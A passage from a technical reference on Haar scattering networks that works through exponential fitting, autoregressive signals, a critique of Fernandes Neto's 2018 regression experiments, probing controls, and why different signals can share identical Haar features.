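Suppose the signal is $2^t+3^t$, which starts 2, 5, 13, 35. The difference divided by the sum is 3/7 = 0.429 for the first pair and 22/48 = 0.458 for the second. If the signal were a single exponential, these ratios would imply growth factors of 2.5 and 2.69, neither of which matches the true factors, 2 and 3. The apparent factor lies between the two and moves towards 3 as the faster term dominates.

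In principle four exact samples are enough to separate the two terms. Every sum of two exponentials obeys a rule of the form

$$x(t+2)=p\,x(t+1)+q\,x(t)$$

with the same $p$ and $q$ at all times. The samples give two equations, $13=5p+2q$ and $35=13p+5q$, with the solution $p=5$ and $q=-6$. The growth factors are then the roots of $z^2=5z-6$, which are 2 and 3. This is Prony's method, named after Gaspard de Prony. According to *On the accuracy of Prony's method for recovery of exponential sums* (2023), it finds $n$ exponentials exactly from $2n$ consecutive samples without error.

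The Haar network keeps this information. Its two-layer features for the example are 55, 41, 25 and 19. Someone who knows that both terms grow and have positive amplitudes also knows which member of each pair came first, and can recover the four samples.

The solution of the two equations is sensitive to small errors. Replacing 13 by 13.1, an error of less than 1 percent in one sample, changes it to $p=3.75$ and $q=-2.825$, and the growth factors to 1.04 and 2.71. The second Haar ratio changes only from 0.458 to 0.455. Signals with quite different pairs of rates can be so similar that no feature computed from them will differ much.

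Cornelius Lanczos made this point in 1956 with data that have since become a standard test for curve-fitting software. NIST's *Lanczos3*, the copy that the US standards institute distributes, contains 24 values of

$$0.0951\,e^{-t}+0.8607\,e^{-3t}+1.5576\,e^{-5t}$$

with five digits each. Varah (1982), in *On Fitting Exponentials by Nonlinear Least Squares*, computed the same curve at 33 points, from 0 to 3.2 in steps of 0.1, and fitted it with only two exponentials. The best fit had decay rates of 1.52 and 4.47, although the true rates are 1, 3 and 5. If each value may be wrong by 0.001, the acceptable pairs also include 1.27 with 4.33 and 1.8 with 4.6.

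Another of his examples has the same three rates but different amplitudes, one of them negative. In this example, the rate pairs (1.45, 20) and (1.7, 5.7) both fit the data within the same tolerance, so the data barely constrain the faster rate. Varah called results with two exponentials dubious and wrote that "those with three or more are almost certainly meaningless".

Even when a mixture is known, its best single-exponential fit may not be unique. For the curve $e^{-t}+0.1\,e^{-0.01t}$ over all times from 0 on, Varah's formulas give exactly the same squared error for single exponentials with decay rates of 0.017 and 0.59, and no other single exponential does better. The exponential with rate 0.017 follows the slow tail, and the one with rate 0.59 follows the fast start.

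Two decays can be distinguished only if the ratio of their time constants exceeds a limit, which *Exponential analysis in physical phenomena* (1999) calculates from the signal-to-noise ratio. The review, which covers methods from semiconductor physics to medical imaging, also notes that digitizing the measurements may itself be a major source of noise.

*On the accuracy of Prony's method* proves that the method is already optimal in the limit where the exponents approach one another and the range of measurements stays fixed, so a better algorithm can help only so much. Structure in the signal helps more. *Separation-free exponential fitting with structured noise* (2025) examines sums whose decay rates follow a pattern, as they do in equations for heat diffusion. Prony's method performs well when the successive rates grow like 1, 4, 9, 16, but recovery is not guaranteed when they grow like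 1, 2, 3, 4.

### An autoregressive process and its pulse response

An autoregressive process of the simplest kind follows the rule

$$x(t)=f\,x(t-1)+\varepsilon(t),$$

where $\varepsilon(t)$ is noise, a fresh random number with mean zero at every step. The coefficient $f$ is the share of each value that carries over to the next, so it measures the memory of the process. With $f=0$ there is no memory and the signal is pure noise. With $f$ close to 1 the signal wanders slowly, and with a negative $f$ it tends to switch sign at every step. The discussion here assumes $-1<f<1$, which keeps the values from growing without limit.

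One way to see the memory is to switch the noise off and feed in a single pulse of size 1. The process then produces $1, f, f^2, f^3$ and so on. For $f$ between 0 and 1 this is an exponential with $b=\ln f$, and its difference-to-sum ratio is

$$R=\frac{1-f}{1+f}.$$

For $f=0.5$ the response is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, and the ratio is 1/3, as in the earlier example. The missing sign does not matter, because the condition $f<1$ rules out growth.

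If the pairing starts at the pulse, the same formula also holds for negative $f$ in the first layer. The ratio is then greater than 1, which is impossible for an exponential with a real rate. But the second-layer ratio depends only on $f^2$, so it is 0.6 for both $f=0.5$ and $f=-0.5$.

Fernandes Neto, who ran regressions on both exponentials and autoregressive signals, also suggested a step, which is a constant input that starts at some moment and stays on. A step brings back the problem of the added constant. With $f=0.5$, a step of size 1 produces 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, which climbs towards 2. The first-layer ratio falls from 0.2 in the first pair to 0.034 in the second and continues towards zero, although $f$ never changes. The differences, 0.5 and 0.125, shrink by the expected factor of $1/f^2 = 4$ per position. Applying the pulse formula to a step response therefore gives an answer that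 depends mainly on how long the record is.

### The same process under steady noise

In most applications nobody can switch off the noise. Suppose that it is Gaussian, meaning that its values follow the bell curve, and that the process has been running long enough to reach a steady state. Let $v$ be the variance of $x(t)$. The correlation between neighbouring values is $f$, so the sum of two neighbours has variance $2v(1+f)$ and their difference has variance $2v(1-f)$. Both have mean zero and follow a bell curve. For such a quantity the mean absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.798, times the square root of the variance. In the ratio of the two expected sizes, this factor and $v$ cancel:

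$$R=\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{1+f}},\qquad f=\frac{1-R^2}{1+R^2}.$$

The ratio under steady noise is the square root of the ratio after a single pulse. For example, a process with $f=0.6$ has a ratio of 0.5 under steady noise and 0.25 after a single pulse.

Statisticians have long used close relatives of this ratio. MathWorld describes one from a 1941 paper by John von Neumann, which compares the squared differences between successive values with the variance of the values and is used to test whether a sequence looks random. The Durbin–Watson statistic applies the same idea to the errors of a regression, dividing the sum of their squared successive differences by the sum of their squares. MathWorld's *Durbin-Watson Statistic* gives $d=2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring errors. The square of the Haar ratio for Gaussian noise is then $d/(4-d)$. With $f=0.6$, $d$ is 0.8,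 so the squared ratio is $0.8/3.2=0.25$ and the Haar ratio is 0.5.

The older statistics use squares, which matters here because the ratio of mean squares is $(1-f)/(1+f)$ for any independent noise with mean zero and finite variance. The ratio of mean absolute values also depends on the shape of the noise distribution. Suppose the noise is zero except for rare, isolated pulses at random times. Averaging over the two positions a pulse can have in a pair then gives a ratio of $1-f$. For $f=0.6$ this is 0.4 instead of the 0.5 for Gaussian noise, and someone who assumed Gaussian noise would estimate $f$ as 0.72.

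Estimating $f$ from a finite record of an autoregressive process adds a random error. The exponential had no such error, because two exact samples are enough to determine the size of its rate. Two samples of the autoregressive process give almost no information about $f$. With 1,024 samples, the typical error is about 0.03, by a rough calculation that assumes $f=0.6$ and Gaussian noise.

In the second layer, the sums of neighbouring pairs also have a known correlation, and the ratio along the path of sums becomes

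$$R_2=\sqrt{\frac{(1-f)(2+f)}{2+f+f^2}}.$$

For $f=0.6$ this is 0.593. *Robust Inference for Time Series Models* (Guerrier and Molinari, 2015) covers the part of the calculation that concerns differences. It gives the variance of Haar wavelet outputs for an autoregressive process at every scale, and its formula agrees with the variances used here in both layers after adjusting for the different scaling of the filters.

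The order-2 feature is almost useless for this family. If $r$ is the correlation between two neighbouring first-layer differences, the second-layer ratio in the branch of differences is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+r}+\sqrt{1-r}}{\sqrt2}-1,\qquad r=-\frac{f(1-f)}{2}.$$

The value computed from this pair of features lies between 0.411 and 0.414 for every $f$ between 0 and 1. We would need an enormous record to learn anything about the memory of the process from such a small variation. The same pair of features gives the rate of an exponential exactly, even with an unknown constant added.

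### One value, three readings

The same first-layer ratio can come from a sinusoid, an exponential or an autoregressive process, and the ratio alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. For a ratio of 0.5, a sinusoid has frequency $2\arctan 0.5=0.927$, a period of about 6.8 samples. If the signal is an exponential, $(1+R)/(1-R)$ is 3, so it triples or shrinks to a third at every step. If it is an autoregressive process under Gaussian noise, $f$ is 0.6.

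Reading a feature as a parameter thus requires choosing a signal family from other information, such as knowledge of how the signal arose. Details within a family matter too, since someone who mistook the same autoregressive signal for a pulse response would get $f=1/3$ from the same ratio.

Further layers supply some of the missing evidence, because the ratios of the three signals change differently with scale:

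| Assumed signal | Parameter if $R_1=0.5$ | Layer 2, path of sums | Layer 3, path of sums | Layer 2, branch of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoid | $\omega=0.927$ | 1.33 | 3.43 | 0.40 |
| Exponential | $\lvert b\rvert=\ln 3$ | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Autoregressive process with Gaussian noise | $f=0.6$ | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

If the record is long enough, a second-layer ratio near 0.59 along the path of sums would rule out the other two candidates. The branch of differences would separate the exponential from the rest, but 0.40 and 0.41 are too close to distinguish a sinusoid from noise with memory in any ordinary record. The trend across positions also helps identify the exponential, because only the exponential grows or shrinks steadily from one pair to the next.

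Guerrier and Molinari turn the comparison of scales into a general method of estimation. The user chooses a model, measures the variance of the Haar wavelet outputs at each scale, and finds the parameter values whose theoretical variances best match the measured ones. The method requires at least as many scales as parameters, and each additional scale requires a record twice as long.

The variance changes with scale in quite different ways across the families of processes that Guerrier and Molinari consider. Each time the scale doubles, the variance halves for pure noise and quadruples for a steady drift. For a random walk, which is the autoregressive rule with $f=1$, it nearly doubles at large scales. They prove that the complete set of variances determines the parameters of an autoregressive process, even when each value depends on more than one previous value. The same holds for certain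 sums of such processes with pure noise and rounding error.

These proofs assume a chosen model. Without one, the variances at all scales together may not determine a signal's frequency content. Guerrier and Molinari cite a 1998 work by Greenhall on signals with different frequency content whose variances agree at every scale. Some of the models on their list also overlap. A moving-average process adds a fixed multiple of the previous random number to each new one. Guerrier and Molinari exclude combinations of this process with pure noise or rounding error because the method cannot identify the parameters of such combinations.

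By their formulas, pure noise of variance 1 plus rounding error of the kind they describe, with $Q^2 = 1$, has exactly the same Haar variance at every scale as a moving-average process with a coefficient of −0.382 and a noise variance of 2.618. An engineer calibrating a sensor could use those variances to estimate either the size of the rounding error or the coefficient of a moving average, and a longer record would not show which model was right.

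## The 2018 regression experiments behind the claim

The claim that Haar features have an understandable mathematical meaning rests on five regressions that Fernandes Neto ran on simulated signals. Each explained more than 90 percent of the variance of its target. But four of the five predicted a value of the signal rather than the parameter that generated it. The regression formulas also contain the time or the parameter as a factor, so they can fit well even when the features contribute little.

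### Four layers, a tuned pairing and least squares

In each experiment, Fernandes Neto simulated a signal, computed its features with a four-layer Haar network, and fitted a linear regression on the features by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors. Four layers give 16 features at each output position, one for each path. A record of 1,024 samples produces 64 output positions.

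He did not pair neighbours. In layer $j$, his rule pairs the value at position $n$ with the one at position

$$n+2^{1-j}N\sigma+\tau,$$

where $N$ is the length of the record, $\sigma$ a scale and $\tau$ a shift. He tuned $\sigma$ and $\tau$ so that the regression would reproduce a thinned-out copy of the signal as closely as possible, but the paper does not give the resulting values. Only a gap of half the layer's length, as with $\sigma=1/2$ and $\tau=0$, pairs every value exactly once. Any other gap uses some values twice and leaves others out. With the half-length gap, the first output position combines samples 1, 65, 129 and so on up to 961. Its features then summarise the whole record, although the paper treats each position as a local neighbourhood.

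The printed recursion contains an error. Its formulas for features $2q$ and $2q+1$ of a layer both use feature $2q$ of the previous layer, so the second layer would need feature 2 of the first layer, which has only features 0 and 1. Cheng and colleagues use feature $q$ instead, as do Chen and colleagues, and it makes sense to read the experiments with that original definition.

The paper has two regression formulas. It uses $\beta$ both for the signal parameter and for the regression coefficients, so here $\theta$ stands for the parameter and $c_k$ for the coefficients. The reconstruction formula predicts one sample for each output position of a single signal:

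$$\hat x(t_n)=\sum_k c_k\,t_n\,S_4(n,k),\qquad t_n=16(n-1)+1.$$

Here $S_4(n,k)$ is feature $k$ at position $n$ of the fourth layer. The middle-sample formula compares many signals with different parameters. It averages each feature over all positions, giving $\bar S_k(\theta)$, and predicts the sample in the middle of the record:

$$\hat x\!\left(\tfrac N2,\theta\right)=\sum_k c_k\,\theta\,g\big(\bar S_k(\theta)\big),$$

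where $g$ is a function that the user may choose. The paper does not say which function the experiments used.

| Signal | Target of the regression | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Sinusoid $\sin(2\pi\theta t/3600)$ | Values of the signal | 99 percent |
| Exponential $e^{\theta t/3600}$ | Values of the signal | 99 percent |
| Noisy growth model, $\theta=0.005$ | Values of the signal over time | 96.11 percent |
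| Noisy growth model, given $\theta$ | State at any chosen time | 91.5 percent |
| Autoregressive process | The autoregressive coefficient | 96.63 percent |

The growth model describes a population that grows at the rate $\theta$ while it is small and levels off at a capacity $C$:

$$x(t)=x(t-1)+\frac{\theta}{C}\,x(t-1)\,\big[C-x(t-1)\big]+\varepsilon(t).$$

For the sinusoids, $\theta$ ran from −6 to 6 and $t$ from 1 to 1,024. Fernandes Neto writes that he followed the same scheme for the exponentials but does not restate the range. He also does not say which formula produced either 99 percent result. He speaks of reconstructing the signal, which suggests the reconstruction formula, but he also averaged the features for each value of $\theta$, which suggests the other formula.

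### The figures with and without the absolute value

Two of the paper's figures show the features of one sinusoid in a three-layer network, first with the absolute value and then without it. Both use the same pairing, which Fernandes Neto did not tune for these figures. He points out that the features with the absolute value are symmetric around positions 300, 2,300, 4,300, 6,300 and 8,300, where the maxima and minima lie, and mark a change of sign near 1,300. Without the absolute value, he writes, the features reproduce only the average cyclical components.

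Both observations follow from the definition. Without the absolute value, each layer only adds and subtracts shifted copies of the sinusoid, so every feature is a sinusoid of the same frequency with its own height and starting point. Cheng and colleagues note that the network then computes a Walsh transform, a standard linear transform built from sums and differences. Taking the absolute value turns the differences into rectified waves, which have a corner at every zero.

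The symmetry points show where the wave is in its cycle. They are 2,000 positions apart, which is half a period, so one could calculate the frequency from their spacing. But the same spacing is visible in the original curve. The figures do not relate the size of any feature to a frequency.

A third figure comes closer to that, because it plots the averaged features of a four-layer network against $\theta$, with one colour for each feature, and shows that they change with the parameter. To read the parameter from a feature, one would also need to know the shape of its curve and whether the curve would stay the same for a sinusoid with a different amplitude or phase. Fernandes Neto kept the amplitude and phase fixed.

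### What the formulas supply by themselves

The reconstruction formula multiplies every feature by the time $t$. The ramp $x(t)=t$, for example, has equal differences between neighbours. A constant feature multiplied by $t$ reproduces this ramp with an R² of 100 percent, but the shape comes entirely from the time index. This example and the other calculations in this section were made for this reference, except where the text names a source.

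Something similar may have helped with the growth model. If the population starts at a tenth of its capacity and grows at the rate 0.005 without noise, it reaches 95 percent of capacity after 1,024 steps, and a straight line in time explains about 98.5 percent of the curve's variance. The paper gives neither the starting value nor the size of the noise, so readers can't tell how much the reported 96.11 percent improves on a straight line.

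The number of coefficients also affects the fit. With 16 features and 64 positions, least squares explains about a quarter of the variance of a random target unrelated to the features. Testing the regression on held-out samples would expose this effect, but Fernandes Neto reports no such test for any of the five experiments. He also reports no rival method, and his conclusion lists a comparison with traditional tools as future work.

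The middle-sample formula has a more serious problem. Its target is the 512th sample, not $\theta$, and that sample is one of the network's 1,024 input values. The formula also multiplies every feature by $\theta$, so using it requires already knowing $\theta$.

When the sinusoid starts at phase zero, replacing $\theta$ with $-\theta$ flips the sign of the middle sample but changes none of the Haar features except the signed sums. Multiplying the features by $\theta$ restores the missing sign. At $\theta=0$, the printed formula predicts 0 whatever the features are, which is correct for the sinusoid but wrong for the exponential, whose middle sample is then 1. He must therefore have added a constant term or used a different formula for the exponential.

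### The same fit without a network

If $\theta$ is spread evenly from −6 to 6, as for the sinusoids, the middle sample of the exponential, $e^{512\,\theta/3600}=e^{0.142\,\theta}$, rises from 0.43 to 2.35. A straight line in $\theta$ alone, with no network, then explains about 95 percent of the sample's variance. A parabola explains 99.9 percent, more than the reported regression.

The middle sample of the sinusoid is $\sin(0.894\,\theta)$. A straight line explains only 11 percent of it, but the four powers $\theta$, $\theta^3$, $\theta^5$ and $\theta^7$ together explain more than 99.9 percent. The regression combined 16 features, each multiplied by $\theta$. If those features vary smoothly with the parameter, a good fit is unsurprising and is little evidence of what any of them measures.

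The sinusoids were also very slow. With 1,024 samples and a divisor of 3,600, the fastest completed $6\times1024/3600=1.71$ cycles, and every sinusoid with $\theta$ between −3.5 and 3.5 completed less than one. Over so short a span, a sinusoid looks like a ramp or a single hump. The closed forms for Haar features of a sinusoid describe averages over whole cycles, so these experiments could hardly have confirmed them.

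A fitted curve, unlike a formula, can fail outside the range it was fitted on. The polynomial with four powers, fitted from −6 to 6, gives −9.3 at $\theta=8$, where the true middle sample is 0.76.

### The autoregressive coefficient

The last experiment comes closest to a recovery test because its target is the parameter itself. Fernandes Neto sent a step or a single pulse into an autoregressive process, computed the features of the response, and used them to estimate the coefficient. His figure plots the estimated coefficients against the true ones. A closed form shows that the features of a pulse response contain the coefficient.

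Even so, the 96.63 percent score is hard to interpret. He writes that he followed the middle-sample formula, which would multiply each feature by the coefficient that the regression is supposed to find. A single constant feature would then give a perfect score. His lower score may mean that he left the coefficient out, but he does not say so in the paper.

The experiment also doesn't compare the network with a simpler method. Without noise, the second sample of the response to a pulse of size 1 equals the coefficient, so an R² of 100 percent requires no network. For a step of size 1, subtracting the first sample from the second is enough. Noise makes these shortcuts less accurate, and a network that combines many samples could do better. Showing this would require reporting the noise level and the errors of both the network and the shortcut.

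Fernandes Neto states in his introduction that he does not intend to prove that the concept applies everywhere or to verify the conditions under which it holds. His conclusion suggests studying when the network performs better or worse. The experiments support the claim that Haar features of simple signals vary with the signal's parameters and that a linear regression can use these features, but they do not establish that a particular feature is a frequency or a rate.

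### A follow-up on accuracy

Later in 2018, Fernandes Neto, de Losso and colleagues made some of the missing comparisons in *Deep Haar Scattering Networks in Pattern Recognition*. They tested Haar networks on 18 public datasets for classifying time series and on five for forecasting. The follow-up repeats the indexing error in the printed recursion, but its pseudocode uses the correct index.

Fernandes Neto and colleagues passed features from several layers to a classifier, often after reducing them to their maximum, median or mean, or to a set of statistics such as autocorrelations. They also tried replacing the absolute value with other functions, and for 13 of the 18 classification datasets the reported network uses the hyperbolic tangent or the sigmoid, which are both smooth and S-shaped. The hyperbolic tangent keeps the sign of a difference, which the absolute value removes, so formulas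 derived for the original network do not carry over.

They report beating the best published algorithms on 4 of the 18 datasets:

| Dataset | Haar network | Best earlier result | Function used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG 200 | 91.0 percent | 89.1 percent | Hyperbolic tangent |
| Chlorine Concentration | 88.0 percent | 84.6 percent | Hyperbolic tangent |
| Inline Skate | 63.4 percent | 55.3 percent | Absolute value |
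| Insect Wings | 63.9 percent | 63.9 percent | Sigmoid |

Insect Wings is a tie at the reported precision. For Inline Skate, the experiment used a different split of training and test data because the original training set was too small for its classifier, so the results are not directly comparable. That leaves two clear wins, both achieved without the absolute value. Where the network lost, its accuracy was about 10 percent lower, in relative terms, than that of the best algorithm.

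In forecasting, the network's R² on held-out data was above 88 percent for all five series. The R² of the two standard methods, ARIMA (an extension of the autoregressive process) and exponential smoothing, ranged from 27 to 98 percent. The network's largest advantage was on atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, where its R² was 88 percent and the standard methods' were 43 and 27. On airline passengers, one of the standard methods had a higher R² than the network, 98 percent against 94.

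Part of this success may come from outside the network. To predict the future, the method must first extend the features with Fourier series, which are sums of sinusoids and suit data with a yearly cycle very well. The ARIMA models listed for comparison have no seasonal terms, although most of the series are monthly or quarterly.

The follow-up tests the method's accuracy but not what its features mean. Its evidence for transparency is two figures. One shows the features of normal heartbeats and heart attacks forming separate clusters, and the other shows the features of a gas consumption series as a heat map. Separate clusters explain why a classifier succeeds, but they do not show which property of a heartbeat any feature measures. *Deep Haar Scattering Networks in Unidimensional Pattern Recognition Problems*, a working-paper version by Fernandes Neto, Garcia and colleagues (2019), reports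 the same 4 out of 18 and lists easy structural assessment as another advantage of the method.

### Why a good fit needs controls

Researchers who study trained neural networks face the same difficulty with probing, a common method in which they fit a simple regression or classifier, called a probe, to predict a known quantity from a network's features. If the probe succeeds, the features contain information about the quantity. But that information may have been easy to obtain from the input, or the probe may have done most of the computation needed to predict the quantity.

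*Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the resulting consensus that a probe's accuracy means something only in comparison with a stated control. A sufficiently flexible probe can recover any quantity computable from the input. A linear probe's failure is also weak evidence, because it shows only that the probe could not recover the quantity at that point in the network.

One control is to train the probe on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes these control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. If the two accuracies are almost equal, the probe's success on the real task does not show whether the features encode the quantity.

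Another control is to change the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon seemed to show responses to photographs of people.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on trained language models with probes on copies whose weights are random. In one experiment, it used a probe to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The probe did better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but a statistical test could not distinguish its accuracy at any layer from that on 100 random copies.

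A second experiment in the same work used R², as Fernandes Neto did. A linear regression predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a model's internal numbers for their names. It reached an R² of about 0.45 before the first layer, and still about 0.38 after layers with random weights. The trained layers eventually did better than the random ones, but comparing them only with guessing would have greatly overstated their contribution.

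Random features are also strong competitors for time series. In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) compared seven pretrained networks with untrained copies of the same design. In 183 comparisons on classification tasks, pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 2.58 percentage points. ROCKET, an older method that uses random filters, had a higher mean accuracy than any of the pretrained networks on the 24 datasets common to all methods.

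Other studies use simpler or more specific controls. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (2026) includes a probe given only six summary statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) keeps one property of the trained weights and randomises the rest to help show which property matters.

The same controls work with small changes for a scattering network, which has no training to undo. One can replace the wavelets with random filters of the same lengths, or the Haar pairing with a random one, and keep the number of features the same. For a long record of a sinusoid, pairing neighbours gives a difference-to-sum ratio that depends on the frequency. Pairing samples at random gives a ratio close to 1 for every frequency, because the two samples in a pair are equally likely to reinforce or cancel each other. If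 a regression recovered the frequency equally well with random pairing, its success would not come from the Haar pairing.

### A sound recovery test

A recovery test should use the parameter as its target and exclude it from the inputs. The parameter must also be one that the features can determine. For a sinusoid of unknown phase, they can determine the magnitude of the frequency but not its sign.

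Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide a good example to follow in *Dynamical Parameters*. They tested whether linear probes could recover parameters such as the frequency of an oscillation or the coefficient of an autoregressive process from nine pretrained forecasting networks. For each parameter, they generated about 131,000 signals to train the probe, 16,000 to choose its settings and 33,000 for a single final test. The oscillations had random phases and strong noise. In the tests where probes identified the type of signal, every oscillation completed at least two cycles.

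Yang and colleagues also fitted probes to the raw samples. These probes came close to the best attainable result for the slope of a trend and the rate of an exponential, so a network that makes those parameters recoverable has only preserved what was already easy to read. For the frequency and the autoregressive coefficient, the probes on raw samples scored about zero, so the networks had made these parameters easier to read. Even for the frequency, though, the networks reached only 44 to 76 percent of the correlation achieved by a statistical estimate that used the signal's formula.

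Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, likewise found frequencies harder to recover with linear probes than autoregressive coefficients or trends. They held out a random fifth of their signals, which guards against memorising individual signals, but the held-out signals still come from the same range of parameters as the rest. When the signals have no noise and differ only in $\theta$, each test signal lies between two almost identical training signals, so any smooth curve fitted to the training signals will pass the test.

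A stricter test would hold out whole ranges of periods, for example by training on periods of 8 to 20 and 40 to 100 samples and testing on periods of 20 to 40 and 100 to 200 samples. A regression that captures the relation between features and frequency should still work on the held-out ranges, while one that fits a flexible curve, like the polynomial above, will probably fail.

The amplitude and phase must vary as well. All of Fernandes Neto's sinusoids had amplitude 1. Doubling the amplitude doubles every Haar feature, so a linear regression without a constant term would double its estimate of the frequency. A ratio of two features avoids this error. A linear regression cannot divide one feature by another, but if it is given their logarithms, it can subtract them to get the logarithm of the ratio. Using logarithms therefore lets it find the difference-to-sum ratio without making it much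 more flexible.

Noise shows whether the features are useful in practice, because many methods recover a parameter perfectly from exact data. The noise should vary from none to a level at which every method fails. The natural rival is a classical estimator that receives the same samples:

| Parameter | What to vary | Classical estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a sinusoid's frequency | Amplitude, phase, offset, noise | Frequency of the best-fitting sinusoid |
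| Rate of an exponential | Amplitude, final level, noise | Least-squares fit of an exponential plus a constant |
| Autoregressive coefficient | Size and distribution of the noise, length of the record | Correlation between neighbouring samples |

The result should include the typical error in the parameter's units, since R² also depends on the range of values the experimenter chose. Suppose the typical error in $\theta$ is 0.5. If $\theta$ is spread evenly from −6 to 6, R² is 98 percent. If it is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the same error gives an R² of 25 percent.

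Passing such a test would show only that the parameter can be recovered. Finding out what a single feature measures requires comparing its curve with a closed-form expression, at parameter values and amplitudes not used to fit the regression.

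## Different signals with the same features

Different signals within a narrow family, such as growing exponentials, often have different features, but many signals in general share exactly the same features, and no regression or formula applied to those features can tell them apart. The worked examples in this section are original to this reference unless a source is given.

### How a Haar network loses the order of values

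The pairs (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have the sum 4 and the absolute difference 2. One Haar layer keeps the values in each pair and loses only their order.

A second layer loses information about the signal's values as well as their order. With neighbours paired, the signal 7, 3, 4, 2 from the first Haar example has the features 16, 4, 6, 2. From these we can work out that the first-layer sums were 10 and 6 and the differences were 4 and 2, but not which difference belongs to which sum. If 4 belongs to 10, the original pairs were {7, 3} and {4, 2}. If 2 belongs to 10, they were {6, 4} and {5, 1}. The signals 7, 3, 4, 2 and 6, 4, 5, 1 therefore have identical features, although the only value they share is 4.

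Each absolute value in the network discards one sign, which can double the number of signals that have the same features. Two layers on four values contain four absolute values, and 16 signals have the features above: eight arrangements of 7, 3, 4, 2 and eight of 6, 4, 5, 1. Three layers on eight values contain 12 absolute values, so up to 4,096 signals can share features. The limit for $J$ layers and $d$ values is $2^{Jd/2}$.

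Cheng and colleagues show that each feature is a sum of the values in its group, with plus or minus signs that depend on the signal. For the values 7, 3, 4, 2, the order-2 feature is $7-3-4+2=2$. For 6, 4, 5, 1, it is $-6+4+5-1=2$. There is therefore no fixed pattern of pluses and minuses to which this feature responds.

### Limits on distance and energy

The doubling of the sum of squares in each layer, which gave the amplitude of a sinusoid, goes together with a limit on distances. Write $S_Jx$ for the list of outputs after $J$ layers and $\|x\|$ for the square root of the sum of the squared values. Cheng and colleagues prove that

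$$\|S_Jx-S_Jx'\|\le 2^{J/2}\,\|x-x'\|,\qquad \|S_Jx\|=2^{J/2}\,\|x\|.$$

The proof takes one layer at a time. Since $(a+b)^2+(a-b)^2=2(a^2+b^2)$, taking sums and differences multiplies every distance by $\sqrt2$. The absolute value then keeps the size of each number and never moves two numbers further apart. For example, 5 and −3 are 8 apart, but their absolute values are 2 apart.

The inequality guarantees stability. With two layers the factor is 2, so noise of size 0.1 in the signal changes the features by at most 0.2. But the inequality sets no lower limit on how much the features change. The signals 7, 3, 4, 2 and 6, 4, 5, 1 are a distance of 2 apart but have identical features. Identical features therefore prove only that two signals have the same energy, or sum of squares, although a large difference between features does prove that the signals differ. Here the sum of squares is 78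 for both signals and 312, four times as much, for their features.

### Recovering the signal from several pairings

A second network with a different pairing can restore the order. Suppose one network pairs position 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and another pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 1. For the signal 7, 3, 4, 2, the first network's first layer gives {7, 3} and {4, 2}, and the second's gives {3, 4} and {2, 7}. The value at position 2 is in both {7, 3} and {3, 4}, so it must be 3. The values at positions 1, 3 and 4 are then 7, 4 and 2.

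This works because the pairs of both networks link all positions in one closed chain. Cheng and colleagues call two such pairings interlaced, meaning that no smaller set of positions contains the partners of all its members under both pairings. They prove that two interlaced pairings determine the input of one layer whenever it contains more than two different values. With only two values, there may be no position whose value can be worked out first. For example, the signals 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1 produce the pair {1, 0} everywhere in both networks.

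Choosing between two interlaced pairings at each layer of a deep network with $J$ layers gives $2^J$ networks. The outputs of two networks that differ only in their last layer together determine the input to that layer. Working back one layer at a time in this way recovers the signal. The method fails only if some layer contains at most two different values, which has probability zero for a signal drawn at random from a continuous range.

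The proof allows a pairing to combine any two numbers in a layer, including a sum with a difference. Cheng and colleagues call this free pairing. The networks discussed so far combine only features of the same type, and for them the theorem can fail on a very short signal. A signal with four positions allows only three pairings, and under all three a two-layer network gives the signals (7, 3, 4, 2) and (3, 7, 2, 4) the same features.

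Free pairing makes some features harder to describe by their path. If the second layer combines the sum of two positive numbers with their own difference, its outputs are

$$(a+b)+|a-b|=2\max(a,b),\qquad \big|(a+b)-|a-b|\big|=2\min(a,b).$$

Both quantities are easy to interpret, but neither is an average or a variation at some scale, the usual description of a Haar feature.

The number of networks the theorem requires grows quickly with the number of layers, reaching 1,024 for ten layers. Cheng and colleagues call their argument "quite brute-force" and conjecture that the number needed grows only in proportion to $J$. In their experiments, adding networks also improved classification, but the gain became negligible beyond about 40. A classifier may do well with far fewer networks than are needed for the features to determine the signal.

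### Pairings learned from data

Random pairings classify poorly, so Cheng and colleagues learn them from unlabelled examples. Absolute values push different signals closer together, and the aim is to keep the training examples as spread out as possible. A simplified version of this criterion makes the total size of all the outputs as small as possible. The total of the sums is the same for every pairing, so only the differences count, and the algorithm looks for the pairing that minimises

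$$\sum_i\ \sum_{\text{pairs }(m,n)}\big|S_jx_i(m)-S_jx_i(n)\big|,$$

where $x_i$ are the training signals and $S_jx_i(m)$ is the $m$th output of layer $j$. It does this for one layer after another.

Trying every pairing would take too long, since even 16 values can be paired in about two million ways. The Blossom algorithm, which Jack Edmonds found in the 1960s, solves this matching problem exactly, and its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of values.

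The method can find which measurements are related. Cheng and colleagues shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits in the same way in every image, so the algorithm had no information about which pixels had been neighbours. With 50 learned networks and a trained classifier, they misclassified 0.90 percent of the test images. With unshuffled images and pairings of neighbouring pixels, the error was 0.59 percent. The learned pairings nearly always joined true neighbours in the early layers, but did so less reliably in deeper ones.

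They also prove a guarantee for the first layer in a simple case, where $d$ positions form a ring and the signals are Gaussian with the same statistics all around it. If neighbours are more strongly correlated than other positions, a number of training signals proportional to $d\log d$ is enough to find a pairing of neighbours with high probability.

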